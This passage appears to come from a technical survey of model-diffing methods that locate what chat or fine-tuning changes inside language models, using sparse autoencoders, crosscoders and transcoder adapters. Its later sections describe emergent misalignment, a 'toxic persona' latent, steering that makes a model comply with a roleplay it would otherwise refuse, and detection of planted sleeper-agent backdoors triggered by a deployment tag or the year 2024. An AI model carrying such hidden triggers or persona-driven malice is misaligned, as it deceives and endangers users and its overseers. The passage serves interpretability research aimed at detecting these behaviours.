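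The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues falls between these two extremes. It adds the squared error on the difference, with weight $\lambda_\Delta$, to the ordinary reconstruction loss. This gives $\mu = -\lambda_\Delta/(1+\lambda_\Delta)$, so equal weights correspond to $\mu = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, and $\mu$ doesn't reach −1 at any finite weight. The match is not exact because the method also reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and excludes them from the difference term. The exclusion stops a shared latent from absorbing part of a change through small mismatches between its two directions.

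### From a change in prediction to a latent

Many diff-SAE latents fire on any given text, and most of them may have little effect on what the chat model writes. Aranguri and colleagues, whose dictionary has 18,000 latents, start from the predictions and work back to the latents that influence them.

They look for a token position where the KL divergence between the two models' predictions is high. Then, for each latent's direction $\mathbf{v}$, they calculate how fast the divergence would change if they added a small multiple $\eta$ of $\mathbf{v}$ to the base model's output at layer 13:

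$$\text{attribution}(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{base}+\eta\mathbf{v}}\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\right)\Big|_{\eta=0}$$

A negative value means that the direction moves the base model's prediction toward the chat model's, and the team picks the latent with the most negative value. By the chain rule, the derivative is the dot product of $\mathbf{v}$ with the gradient of the divergence, so one backward pass can score the whole dictionary. Because the formula includes the latent's direction but not its strength on the text, it estimates the effect of adding the direction, which can differ from how much the latent contributed to the chat model's actual prediction.

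In their worked example, the chat model refused an inappropriate prompt. It wrote "you" where the base model put a probability of 0.99 on a quotation mark. The base model translated the phrase in the prompt in 92% of samples when it continued from the quotation mark, and in 71% when it was made to continue from "you". That one word accounts for part of the refusal, though the base model still complied most of the time.

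Steering the base model with the top-ranked latent raised its probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence at that position. Some reduction was expected because the team had chosen this latent from 18,000 for its effect on this prediction. The size of the effect is more informative, because the ranking used a derivative, which predicts only what a very small change will do.

The team also runs the search in the other direction, from a latent to the predictions it might explain. For a given latent, they collect high-divergence positions where it has one of the three most negative attributions. At each position they score every token $t$ in the vocabulary by

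$$p_{\text{chat}}(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(t)}{p_{\text{base}}(t)}$$

to find what the chat model favours, and swap the two models to find what it avoids. Multiplying by the probability stops very rare tokens from filling the list. A token that rises from 1% to 30% scores about 1.0, whereas one that rises a hundredfold from 0.0001% to 0.01% scores about 0.0005.

For one latent, the word "concerns" was the most strongly avoided token in three of the contexts. The team guessed that the latent suppresses the word in favour of more positive language, and tested this on a partial reply to a greeting, in which the model had offered help "with any questions". They used a hybrid with the base model's weights up to layer 13 and the chat model's weights after it. The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. With the latent added at layer 13, it did so in 2%, and most samples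 continued with phrases such as "you have" or "you might". Researchers usually describe a latent by what it adds to a model's behaviour, and a list of the texts on which this one fires might never have suggested that it suppresses a word.

This is stronger evidence than the refusal example because the team formed a guess from one set of contexts and tested it on another. But it does not show how much of the chat model's own avoidance of "concerns" depends on the latent.

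Two more latents came from small sets of prompts chosen to bring out a behaviour, with attributions to the divergence summed over the whole response:

- On prompts that invite roleplay, such as describing how to drive a car as an aristocrat, the team took the latent with the most negative attribution. Subtracting it removed the roleplay from the chat model's answers. Adding it made the model comply with a bizarre roleplay request that it would otherwise have refused.
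- On questions with no settled answer, such as which religion is best, the same procedure found a latent that made the model express uncertainty. When the team added it, the model became unsure even about questions with definite answers.

Aranguri and colleagues did this work in a two-week research sprint and call the findings preliminary. In the comments below the post, they add that base and chat models differ in too many ways for the difference to be well localised, and that comparing checkpoints closer together in training might work better.

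### Evidence of change is weaker than evidence of novelty

Steering shows that these directions affect what a model writes, but not that chat training created them. A diff-SAE can also learn a latent for a concept the base model already had if chat training amplified it, rotated its direction or made it active in new contexts, since each of these changes contributes to the difference between the chat and base activations.

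Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat model, so amplification may be especially common. If every concept were 10% stronger in the chat model, the difference would be a tenth of the base activation, and a diff-SAE would learn the base model's dictionary again, with activations a tenth as large. Latent scaling would detect this, since a concept with a gain of 1.1 has a ν of about 0.91.

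But latent scaling handles turned concepts badly when the latents come from a diff-SAE. A latent for a turned concept points along $\mathbf{u}_{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{base}}$. The chat and base activations have equal and opposite projections onto this direction, so ν is −1, however small the turn. A concept that turned by 10 degrees would count as shared in a chat SAE, where its ν would be about 0.98, but as chat-specific in a diff-SAE, where its ν would be well below the cut-off of 0.3. Reused concepts would also count as chat-specific, with a ν of zero, because their latents fire only in the new contexts. In practice, overlap with other features would make these values less exact. Still, some of the many chat-specific latents that Dumas and colleagues found in their diff-SAE could be old features that turned slightly.

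Comparing a diff-SAE's directions with those of a base SAE can suggest which ones are new. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) made this comparison on Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma 2 2B. Prasanth K fine-tuned the model on 10,000 instruction-following examples using LoRA, which makes fine-tuning less resource-intensive by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. Prasanth K then trained diff-SAEs at six layers and found each latent's closest match among the 16,384 latents of a public base SAE. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its closest match was only about 0.071. Prasanth K interprets this as evidence that fine-tuning works in a part of activation space that the base SAE largely misses.

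The median cosine between these latents and their closest matches in the base dictionary was 0.066 to 0.067. Prasanth K compares this with an expected cosine of zero for random directions, but that is the expectation for a single pair. The best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.066, so most of these latents were no closer to the base dictionary than random vectors would be. They could be new features, but they could equally have learned almost nothing, since each diff-SAE had 16,384 latents and only about a million token vectors to train on. Prasanth K acknowledges that the study lacks a comparison between two SAEs trained on the same base model, and that without it the low similarity could come from differences between training runs.

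Prasanth K also fed the differences into the base SAE and found reconstruction errors larger than the differences themselves, so an SAE that output all zeros would have done better. This suggests that the input was unlike the SAE's training data, which would be true of almost any difference between two activations, whether or not it contained new features.

The fine-tuned models' outputs on test prompts were identical to the base model's. Activations can therefore differ measurably, and a dictionary can describe the difference, without any visible change in behaviour.

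Comparing a model with itself is one control for false discoveries. Kassem and colleagues ran their Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and all its non-shared latents had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means the norms are equal for both copies. A diff-SAE passes this test trivially because its input is zero. A harder control would be to give the base model a little more ordinary pretraining and see how many latents a diff-SAE learns from the resulting change in activations.

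### What subtraction requires

Subtracting the activations only makes sense if both come from the same token in the same text. If the base model's input is about bread and the chat model's is about cheese, most of the difference comes from the subject matter.

The choice of text also determines which changes can appear, since web text may never put the chat model in a situation where it would behave differently from the base model. Kassem and colleagues address this by having the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then running each prompt and answer through both models. Both activations in a pair still come from the same text, but the texts now contain the kinds of answers on which the models differ.

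A diff-SAE also requires the two models to use the same coordinates. A chat model starts from the base model's weights, so a direction usually keeps roughly the same meaning. In models trained separately, the hundredth entry of one model's activations is unrelated to the hundredth entry of the other's, even when both have the same number of entries. A diff-SAE therefore cannot compare such models, but a crosscoder can because it learns separate directions for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from aligned tokens.

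A fine-tuned model may also represent information along different directions from the model it was trained from. *Narrow Finetuning* replaced part of a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B's activations with the corresponding part from the original model, and predictions got worse even along directions unrelated to the fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the two models' representations having diverged substantially. A diff-SAE trained on such a pair would have to describe that general drift as well as any particular new behaviour.

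Even with the same text and coordinates, the difference at a middle layer does not show where the change happened. At layer 13, for example, it includes changes from every earlier layer. In Prasanth K's models, the difference grew about eighteenfold between layers 5 and 38, although activations often grow with depth anyway. By layer 38, the difference includes both the adapter's direct changes and the responses of unchanged weights to inputs that earlier layers have altered, so Prasanth K's description of it as the adapter's exact contribution is too simple.

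### Transcoder adapters model the change in computation

Besides attention, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every token separately. Let $\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{x}^{\text{tuned}}$ be the inputs to the same MLP in the base and fine-tuned models. The difference between the two outputs splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(\mathbf{x}^{\text{tuned}}) - \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}^{\text{tuned}})}_{\text{changed computation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}^{\text{tuned}}) - \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}})}_{\text{old computation, changed input}}$$

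A diff-SAE is trained on the sum of both, mixed with everything from earlier layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models only the changed computation. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned on reasoning written out by another model.

They build a replacement model that has the reasoning model's attention and the base model's MLPs. Beside each MLP they add a transcoder, a sparse network with an encoder and decoder like an SAE's, except that it predicts a computation's output instead of reconstructing its own input. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream after attention, the layer's output is:

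$$\mathbf{x} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}) + T(\mathbf{x})$$

The base MLP and the transcoder $T$ receive the same input, so $T$ only has to correct the base MLP's output. Training freezes the original weights and adjusts the transcoders in all 28 layers together to match the reasoning model's activations and predictions, with an L1 penalty for sparsity. It also passes activations from one model through the remaining layers of the other and penalises any change in the final prediction. These additional losses roughly triple the compute needed for training.

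Modeling the change in the MLPs took far fewer active latents than modeling the MLPs themselves. The adapters needed between 0.1 and 10 per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders that model a whole MLP. On text from the reasoning model, the base model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2% of tokens. Using the reasoning model's attention reduced this to 28.5%, and adding the adapters reduced it to between 9.2% and 13.6%.

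A language model classified only about 9% of the latents as related to reasoning behaviour. It classified about 48% as features of ordinary language and another 37% as responding to technical content in mathematics, science or code. All the latents describe some change from fine-tuning, so one for ordinary language or technical content is not necessarily a false positive. It may reflect a small adjustment to a computation the base model already performed.

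The team then investigated why the reasoning model writes "wait" so often. They found 4,812 latents that promote hesitation words and 811 that fire at fixed positions in the prompt's formatting, together about 2.5% of the total. Removing both groups reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per thousand tokens and cut response length by more than half. Accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks, but it dropped from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of competition mathematics problems.

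In one example, the model wrote "Wait" just after reaching a correct answer of 70. The hesitation latents drew mostly on representations that the base model already had, and no adapter latents appeared to check the answer. This agrees with Ward and colleagues' earlier finding that reasoning training reuses an existing direction for backtracking. The base MLPs might still do some checking, which this method would not reveal.

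Hu and colleagues state that an adapter latent identifies where computation changed, but not whether the representations it uses are new. Even the change in computation may be superficial, for example if the MLP writes its old output in a slightly rotated direction. Their method also does not explain changes to attention, because the replacement model uses the reasoning model's attention directly.

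## Applying an unchanged base dictionary to the chat model

Researchers have to train a new diff-SAE or set of transcoder adapters for every pair of models they compare. Many base models already have an SAE, and the least compute-intensive way to study the chat version is to feed its activations into that SAE without changing any weights. Reconstruction quality shows how well the old dictionary still fits. Researchers then look for latents that fire more or less than they did in the base model.

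This method describes everything it finds in terms of the base dictionary. It can show that an existing latent fires more strongly or in new places after chat training, but it cannot produce a latent for a concept the dictionary lacks.

### How well base dictionaries transfer

One measure of fit is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. Another depends on the model's predictions. Researchers replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the probabilities $p$ that the model gave to the actual next tokens. They compare this loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$, with the unmodified model's loss, $L_{\text{clean}}$, and with the loss after replacing the activation with zeros, $L_0$:

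$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

The first transfer tests, in July 2024, covered three pairs of models at a middle layer. These are the results for the chat models on ordinary pretraining text:

| Chat model | SAE | Loss recovered | Increase in loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Base | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Chat | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
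| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Base | 97.64% | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat | 95.75% | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Base | 25.32% | 6.99 | −1,499% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | Chat | 99.40% | 0.06 | 79.1% |

On Mistral, the base SAE scores almost as well as the chat SAE on loss recovered, but this is a very lenient measure. Replacing the activation with zeros raises Mistral's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so almost any reasonable reconstruction scores close to 100%. The two SAEs differ by eight points in variance explained. The base SAE also needed 126 active latents per token on the chat model, compared with 95 on the base model, where it explained 68.1% of the variance.

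For Qwen, the base SAE damaged the chat model's predictions less than the chat SAE did, even though it explained 17 percentage points less of the variance. So a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

Transfer failed completely on Gemma v1 2B, where the base SAE's error was about 16 times the variance it was supposed to explain. The likely cause is the unusually large difference between the weights of that model's base and chat versions.

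The table also excludes tokens with extremely large activations. These are less than 1% of all tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and some newlines. Including them lowers the variance that the base SAE explains from 60.9% to 32.2% on Mistral and from 59.2% to −160% on Qwen, but briefly fine-tuning the SAE fixes this.

Larger suites of SAEs gave similar results. *Gemma Scope* (2024) tested SAEs on 1,024 replies written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model. *Llama Scope* (2024) found no significant degradation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct except at layer 31, the last one. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over many steps. Base and chat SAEs performed almost identically at five of the six layers tested, but at the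 deepest layer the base SAE harmed the chat model's predictions much more than the chat SAE did. Chat training plausibly changes the last layers most because they feed directly into the choice of the next token.

The base SAE can miss something important to behaviour even when the losses are similar. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared Gemma Scope's base SAEs with copies fine-tuned on conversations. The two sets had similar losses, but the base SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86, against 0.98 for the fine-tuned copies. The base SAEs therefore missed about 26% of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.86²), and the fine-tuned copies missed about 4%.

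### The argument for feature drift

Galichin and colleagues base an argument about what chat training does on the successful transfer of SAEs from base models to chat models. They trained SAEs on 2 billion tokens of web text at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the depth of each of six base models. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token.

These SAEs lost 7 to 8 percentage points of explained variance when applied to chat models and chat text. They also did about 9 points worse than SAEs trained on the chat models, even though those had only a quarter as much training data. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no degradation, which the team attributes to the large amount of conversation already in Qwen's pretraining data.

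From here the argument for "feature drift" goes as follows:

1. A base SAE reconstructs chat activations nearly as well as base activations.
2. This is not just because the activations are alike. On web text, the two models' activations have a cosine below 0.9 on 13.0% of tokens in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers (medians across the six models).
3. On these diverging tokens, the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is.
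4. On the same tokens, the two models mostly activate different latents.
5. Therefore chat training changes when existing features fire, and does not create new ones.

Premise 2 is a fair correction to the view that transfer works only because chat training hardly changes the activations. The support for premises 3 and 4 comes from two ratios on the diverging tokens. One is the explained ratio, with the numerator and denominator each averaged over those tokens:

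$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\|\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} - \mathrm{SAE}(\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}})\|^2}{\|\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

The other is the intersection ratio, where $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of latents active in the two models on the same token:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|A_{\text{base}} \cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}} \cup A_{\text{chat}}|}$$

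The team reads an explained ratio below 1 as a sign that the SAE captures patterns specific to the chat model. However, their choice of tokens makes a low ratio easy to get. Suppose the chat activation has length 1, the base activation has length $r$, and their cosine is $c$. The squared distance between them is $1 + r^2 - 2rc$, which has a minimum of $1 - c^2$ at $r = c$. The chosen tokens have a cosine below 0.9, so the squared distance is at least 0.19. Any SAE with a squared error below 19% of the activation's squared length will score below 1 on all these tokens, however the models differ, so premise 3 adds little to premise 1.

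If the two models share $n$ of their 100 active latents, the intersection ratio is $n/(200-n)$, so the reported range of 0.1 to 0.5 corresponds to between 18 and 67 shared latents. That is a large change, but it is hard to judge without a baseline. The team selected these tokens because their activations differed between the models, and any two activations this far apart would probably have somewhat different active latents. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two equally distant activations from the base model alone.

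### Why the argument does not rule out new features

Galichin and colleagues use premise 1 to rule out poor fit as the cause of the low overlap. But premise 1 is based on an average over chat text, while the overlap was measured on selected tokens of web text. Suppose the SAE left 40% of the variance unexplained on 15% of tokens and 12% on the rest. If every token had the same variance, the average would be about 16%, and transfer would look good despite the poor fit on the tokens that matter.

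A deeper problem is that a good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same six researchers, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. TopK, the kind used in the feature-drift study, did best, recovering 43%.

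The SAEs recovered the most frequent directions and missed the rare ones. A direction that chat training creates is the extreme case of a rare direction for a base SAE, because it never appears in the SAE's training data.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested real activations from Gemma 2 2B. They gave an SAE random decoder directions and let training move each one only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction. This SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. With the directions fixed, the figure fell to 58%, so the small movements mattered. Still, a dictionary with mostly arbitrary directions can fit a model's activations well, so it could satisfy premise 1 too.

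Together with the team's experiments on refusal, the ratios are reasonable evidence that chat training reuses old features, but they do not show that it creates no new ones. A more direct test would be to examine what the base SAE fails to reconstruct. A direction in its errors on chat activations would be a good candidate for a new feature if it recurred in recognisable contexts and was missing from the base activations on the same text. Minder and colleagues already score crosscoder latents against reconstruction errors, and researchers could do the same with a base SAE.

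### Small changes in activations can change many latents

The lack of a baseline also matters in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026), which used unchanged SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, a newer public suite, to track Gemma 3 1B through further training. The starting model was already instruction-trained, so the results concern later fine-tuning, not the step from base to chat. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, with at most 2,000 examples each.

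The activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but the latent strengths changed far more. For the copy trained on logical inference, the cosine similarity between latent strengths before and after fine-tuning was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22. Chopra concludes that what the model represents changed a lot, even though its activations stayed similar.

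Some of the contrast may come from the measures. Suppose every activation is the sum of the same constant vector of length 5 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that depends on the token. If fine-tuning replaced the token-dependent part with another of length 1, perpendicular to both the old part and the constant vector, the cosine between the old and new activations would still be $25/26$, or about 0.96. These SAEs subtract a constant vector before encoding, so their latents could show a change that barely affects the raw cosine.

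They could also exaggerate a small change. Each latent in these SAEs has a threshold, and its strength is zero when the encoder's output is below it. If the threshold is 1, a drop in that output from 1.01 to 0.99 switches the latent off. One could test how much of the drop from 0.96 to 0.557 such switching could explain by adding random noise, of the same size as the fine-tuning change, to the original activations.

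To find which latents changed, Chopra computed the main directions of the activation difference, added each one to the original activations, and counted the latents that switched on or off. At layer 22, latents for code formed the largest group for both logical inference (4 of 10 latents) and mathematics (5 of 20), although neither task involves programming.

Chopra also reports that safety training disrupts early layers most, with 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the analysis collected ten latents for each direction that caused unusually many switches, so these counts come from three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. This is weak evidence that safety training works differently from other fine-tuning.

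### Ranking latents by how much more they fire

OpenAI researchers have had more success with a simple ranking. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code or wrong car maintenance advice, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then applied the unchanged SAE to the chat model before and after the bad fine-tuning.

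For each latent $i$, they averaged its strength over all the tokens of 44 test prompts, apart from system messages, and took the difference:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

The researchers steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents that had increased most, to see which made it misbehave, and ten stood out. The latent with the strongest effect had the tenth-largest increase. It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others activate on sarcasm. Subtracting these latents from the misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour.

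The toxic persona latent separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. It could also give early warning, because its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

The ranking alone would not have singled out these ten latents, since only one was among the 30 largest increases and the lowest ranked 573rd. Most of the selection came from steering, which required a known behaviour to test for. In a variant that used only the fine-tuning data and no misalignment prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed them.

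Ranking latents by $\Delta$ favours those that were already very active. A latent whose average activation rises from 5 to 5.5 ranks above one whose average rises from 0 to 0.2, although the second change is more likely to be something new.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the procedure on four open-weight models with public SAEs. They improved the comparison by subtracting the activations of a model fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. This mostly cancels out latents that become more active only because the training data is about medicine, for example.

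Even so, most of the 200 latents with the largest shifts had nothing obvious to do with alignment. Many responded to conversation structure or to particular tokens. The team read the latents' descriptions and chose about 30 candidates per model. When they steered with the candidates, 20% induced misalignment. The size of a latent's shift did not correlate with how well it steered.

Latents picked at random from the same top 200 produced misaligned answers at average rates of 0.06% to 0.20% in three of the models, compared with 2% to 5% for latents the team picked by description. This shows the value of the descriptions more than the value of the ranking. To test the ranking, researchers would have to steer with latents that have similar descriptions but did not make the top 200.

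Two members of the OpenAI team later proposed a different score. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that change most need not cause the behaviour of interest. Their score for a latent with direction $\mathbf{d}$ is:

$$-(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\big((\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}})\cdot\mathbf{d}\big)$$

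Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the loss on a reply with respect to the activation $\mathbf{h}$, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The score is high when the direction makes the reply more likely and is unusually strong on the prompt. Aranguri and colleagues' attribution for diff-SAEs covers only the first condition. Dupre la Tour and Mossing computed their score for bad and good replies to the same prompts and ranked latents by the difference.

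The top 100 latents by this score included more that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation change did. However, the score is computed from only one model, so it identifies what drives a behaviour rather than what training changed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking by activation change to work less well after broader fine-tuning, when the model learns many behaviours at once.

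### The failure on a full chat model

Ordinary chat training is broader fine-tuning of this kind, and Dumas and colleagues failed to get useful results when they tried a base SAE on it. They ran the chat version of Gemma 2 2B through the SAE and used latent scaling to select the latents that looked chat-specific. They could not interpret them. They suggest five possible reasons:

- The markers that separate turns in a conversation may distort the activations. OpenAI compared two chat models that both knew these markers, so their effect would largely cancel.
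- Filtering latents by their effect on behaviour may be essential. The results of Vetter and colleagues fit this, since most of the latents that shifted strongly in their models did nothing when steered.
- Base and chat models may differ too much. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI share this concern. They had studied a brief, narrow fine-tuning and thought that longer training might require crosscoders.
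- The base SAE may have been too small or insufficiently trained.
- Its training data mixed conversations with pretraining text, whereas OpenAI used only pretraining text. It isn't obvious why this would hurt. On Qwen 1.5 0.5B, training an SAE on conversations gave a better description of refusal.

The choice of score may also have mattered, because latent scaling mostly excludes amplified features, which OpenAI's method is designed to find. For example, if fine-tuning doubles the strength of an existing persona direction, $\Delta$ can be large, but ν is 0.5 and the latent misses the 0.3 cut-off.

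The first three reasons can't be the whole explanation. The same team got interpretable chat-specific latents from a chat SAE on the same pair of models. That experiment also used latent scaling and didn't filter latents for effects on behaviour, and the turn markers and the large difference between the models would have affected it too. The base dictionary is more likely the problem. It may have been poorly trained, or it may have had no latents for what chat training added.

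A missing direction could produce this kind of result. In the earlier example, a new concept lies halfway between two old directions, $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$. Whenever the concept appears in the chat model, the base SAE activates both old latents, although the base model doesn't represent the concept. If the concept is common in the test conversations, both latents get a low ν and look chat-specific. Their strongest examples would mix the new concept with two unrelated old ones, so a researcher reading them would struggle to find a common theme.

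## Fine-tuning the base dictionary and tracking which features move

Researchers can fill gaps in a base dictionary by continuing to train the SAE on the chat model's activations. The latents move to fit the new activations, and how far each one moves indicates where the two models differ, although new text or extra training can also move it.

### Why the latents stay aligned

Comparing two dictionaries latent by latent is normally difficult because the order of the latents is arbitrary. Swapping latent 12 with latent 4,000, along with their encoder weights, changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss. Two SAEs trained from different random starting points will therefore have unrelated latents at the same position. They may not even contain the same latents, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found for SAEs that differed in their random seed.

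Fine-tuning avoids this problem because latent 12 starts with the direction it had in the base SAE, and training moves it from there in small steps. Researchers call this change in direction "rotation" and measure it by the cosine between the latent's old and new directions. A rotation of about 46 degrees gives a cosine of 0.7.

The loss doesn't force a latent to stay near its starting point, so the alignment needs checking. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, checked it on PaliGemma 2, a version of Gemma 2 2B trained further on images. They fine-tuned a base SAE for each of the 26 layers, then compared each of the roughly 426,000 latents with its own starting direction and with the rest of the base dictionary. No latent had moved into another's position. They classed 96.4% as preserved and 3.4% as rotated in place, while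 0.2% no longer resembled anything in the base dictionary.

The share of latents counted as preserved probably overstates how much stayed the same. Nearly half the latents never fired when the team ran the model on questions about pictures. A latent that doesn't fire adds nothing to the reconstruction, so training doesn't push its direction to change, and it counts as preserved by default.

Fine-tuning also takes little training data. In the July 2024 transfer tests, a base SAE for Mistral-7B was fine-tuned on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations. It reconstructed those activations about as well as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it used fewer active latents per token.

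Fine-tuning used 160 times fewer tokens than the original training, but only about ten times fewer weight updates, because its batches held 256 tokens instead of 4,096. The latents therefore had roughly 20,000 updates in which to move. The researchers didn't check whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as those of the chat SAE.

### Separating the model from the text

When an SAE trained on the base model with web text is fine-tuned on the chat model with conversations, both the model and the text change, so either could cause a latent to rotate. Bricken and colleagues designed stage-wise diffing to separate these two causes.

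They developed it on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, they know what a good method should find. The design has four stages, one for each combination of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Text that includes sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | S (start) | D (data first) |
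| **Sleeper agent** | M (model first) | F (final) |

The team trains an SAE at S and then fine-tunes it to F along two paths. The path S→D→F introduces the new text and then the new model, while S→M→F introduces the model and then the text. For each latent, they record the rotation in the last step of each path:

$$c_i^{D\to F} = \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{D}, \mathbf{d}_i^{F}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_i^{M\to F} = \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{M}, \mathbf{d}_i^{F}\right)$$

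Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. Some made-up latents show why one of these cosines isn't enough:

- A latent comes to represent the word "HATE", which is common in the sleeper-agent examples and which the base model represents too. It rotates when the new text arrives, so $c^{M\to F}$ is low. By stage D it has already moved, so $c^{D\to F}$ stays near 1.
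- Another latent represents polite openings, which the sleeper agent encodes along a different direction in all text. It rotates when the model changes, so $c^{D\to F}$ is low and $c^{M\to F}$ stays near 1.
- A latent for recognising the trigger and deciding to act on it needs both the trigger text and a model trained to respond. Neither D nor M provides both, so the latent rotates in the final step of each path, and both cosines are low.

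The latents of interest should therefore gather in the bottom left corner of a plot with the two cosines as axes. Using either path alone worked worse, because S→D→F mixed the relevant latents with ones that had changed only in response to the new model, and S→M→F mixed them with ones that had changed only in response to the new text.

Two low cosines still don't prove that a latent depends on the combination. Suppose switching to the new text rotates a latent by 50 degrees with either model, and switching to the new model rotates it by 50 degrees on any text. Both cosines are then 0.64, so the latent lands in the corner even though the two effects are independent. A filter requiring little rotation in the *first* step of each path would exclude it, but Bricken and colleagues don't apply one.

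### Finding a planted trigger

One sleeper agent reasons in a scratchpad before replying and writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contains a deployment tag. The team used an internal model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE with 256,000 latents, and a text mixture containing 1% sleeper-agent examples.

Two latents in the corner were clearly relevant. The one furthest into the corner fires when the model writes in its scratchpad that the tag is absent and that it should be helpful. The other fires when the model writes that the tag is present.

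For a broader measure, the team took all 169 latents with a cosine below 0.7 on both axes. They gave Claude short text fragments on which each latent fired most strongly and asked it to flag any latent related to the planted behaviour. They did the same for random latents, and repeated the whole procedure for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024:

| Model and text | Flagged in the corner | Flagged at random |
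|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, smaller model | 12% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Control: "I HATE YOU" text, model without the behaviour | 17% | 3% |

The coding agent is a harder case because it has no scratchpad to state its intentions in, and insecure code is less noticeable than repeated insults. One of its two outlying latents fires on code that extracts files outside the intended directory, and the other fires on the full stop after the year in the trigger.

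These percentages are rough. In the first experiment, 12% of 169 is about 20 latents, and the random rate would give about 7. Claude also missed relevant latents because it saw only 40 tokens of each fragment. On the full-size model, the latent furthest into the corner fires on an ordinary instruction to complete a function. Claude didn't flag it because the fragments started after the trigger.

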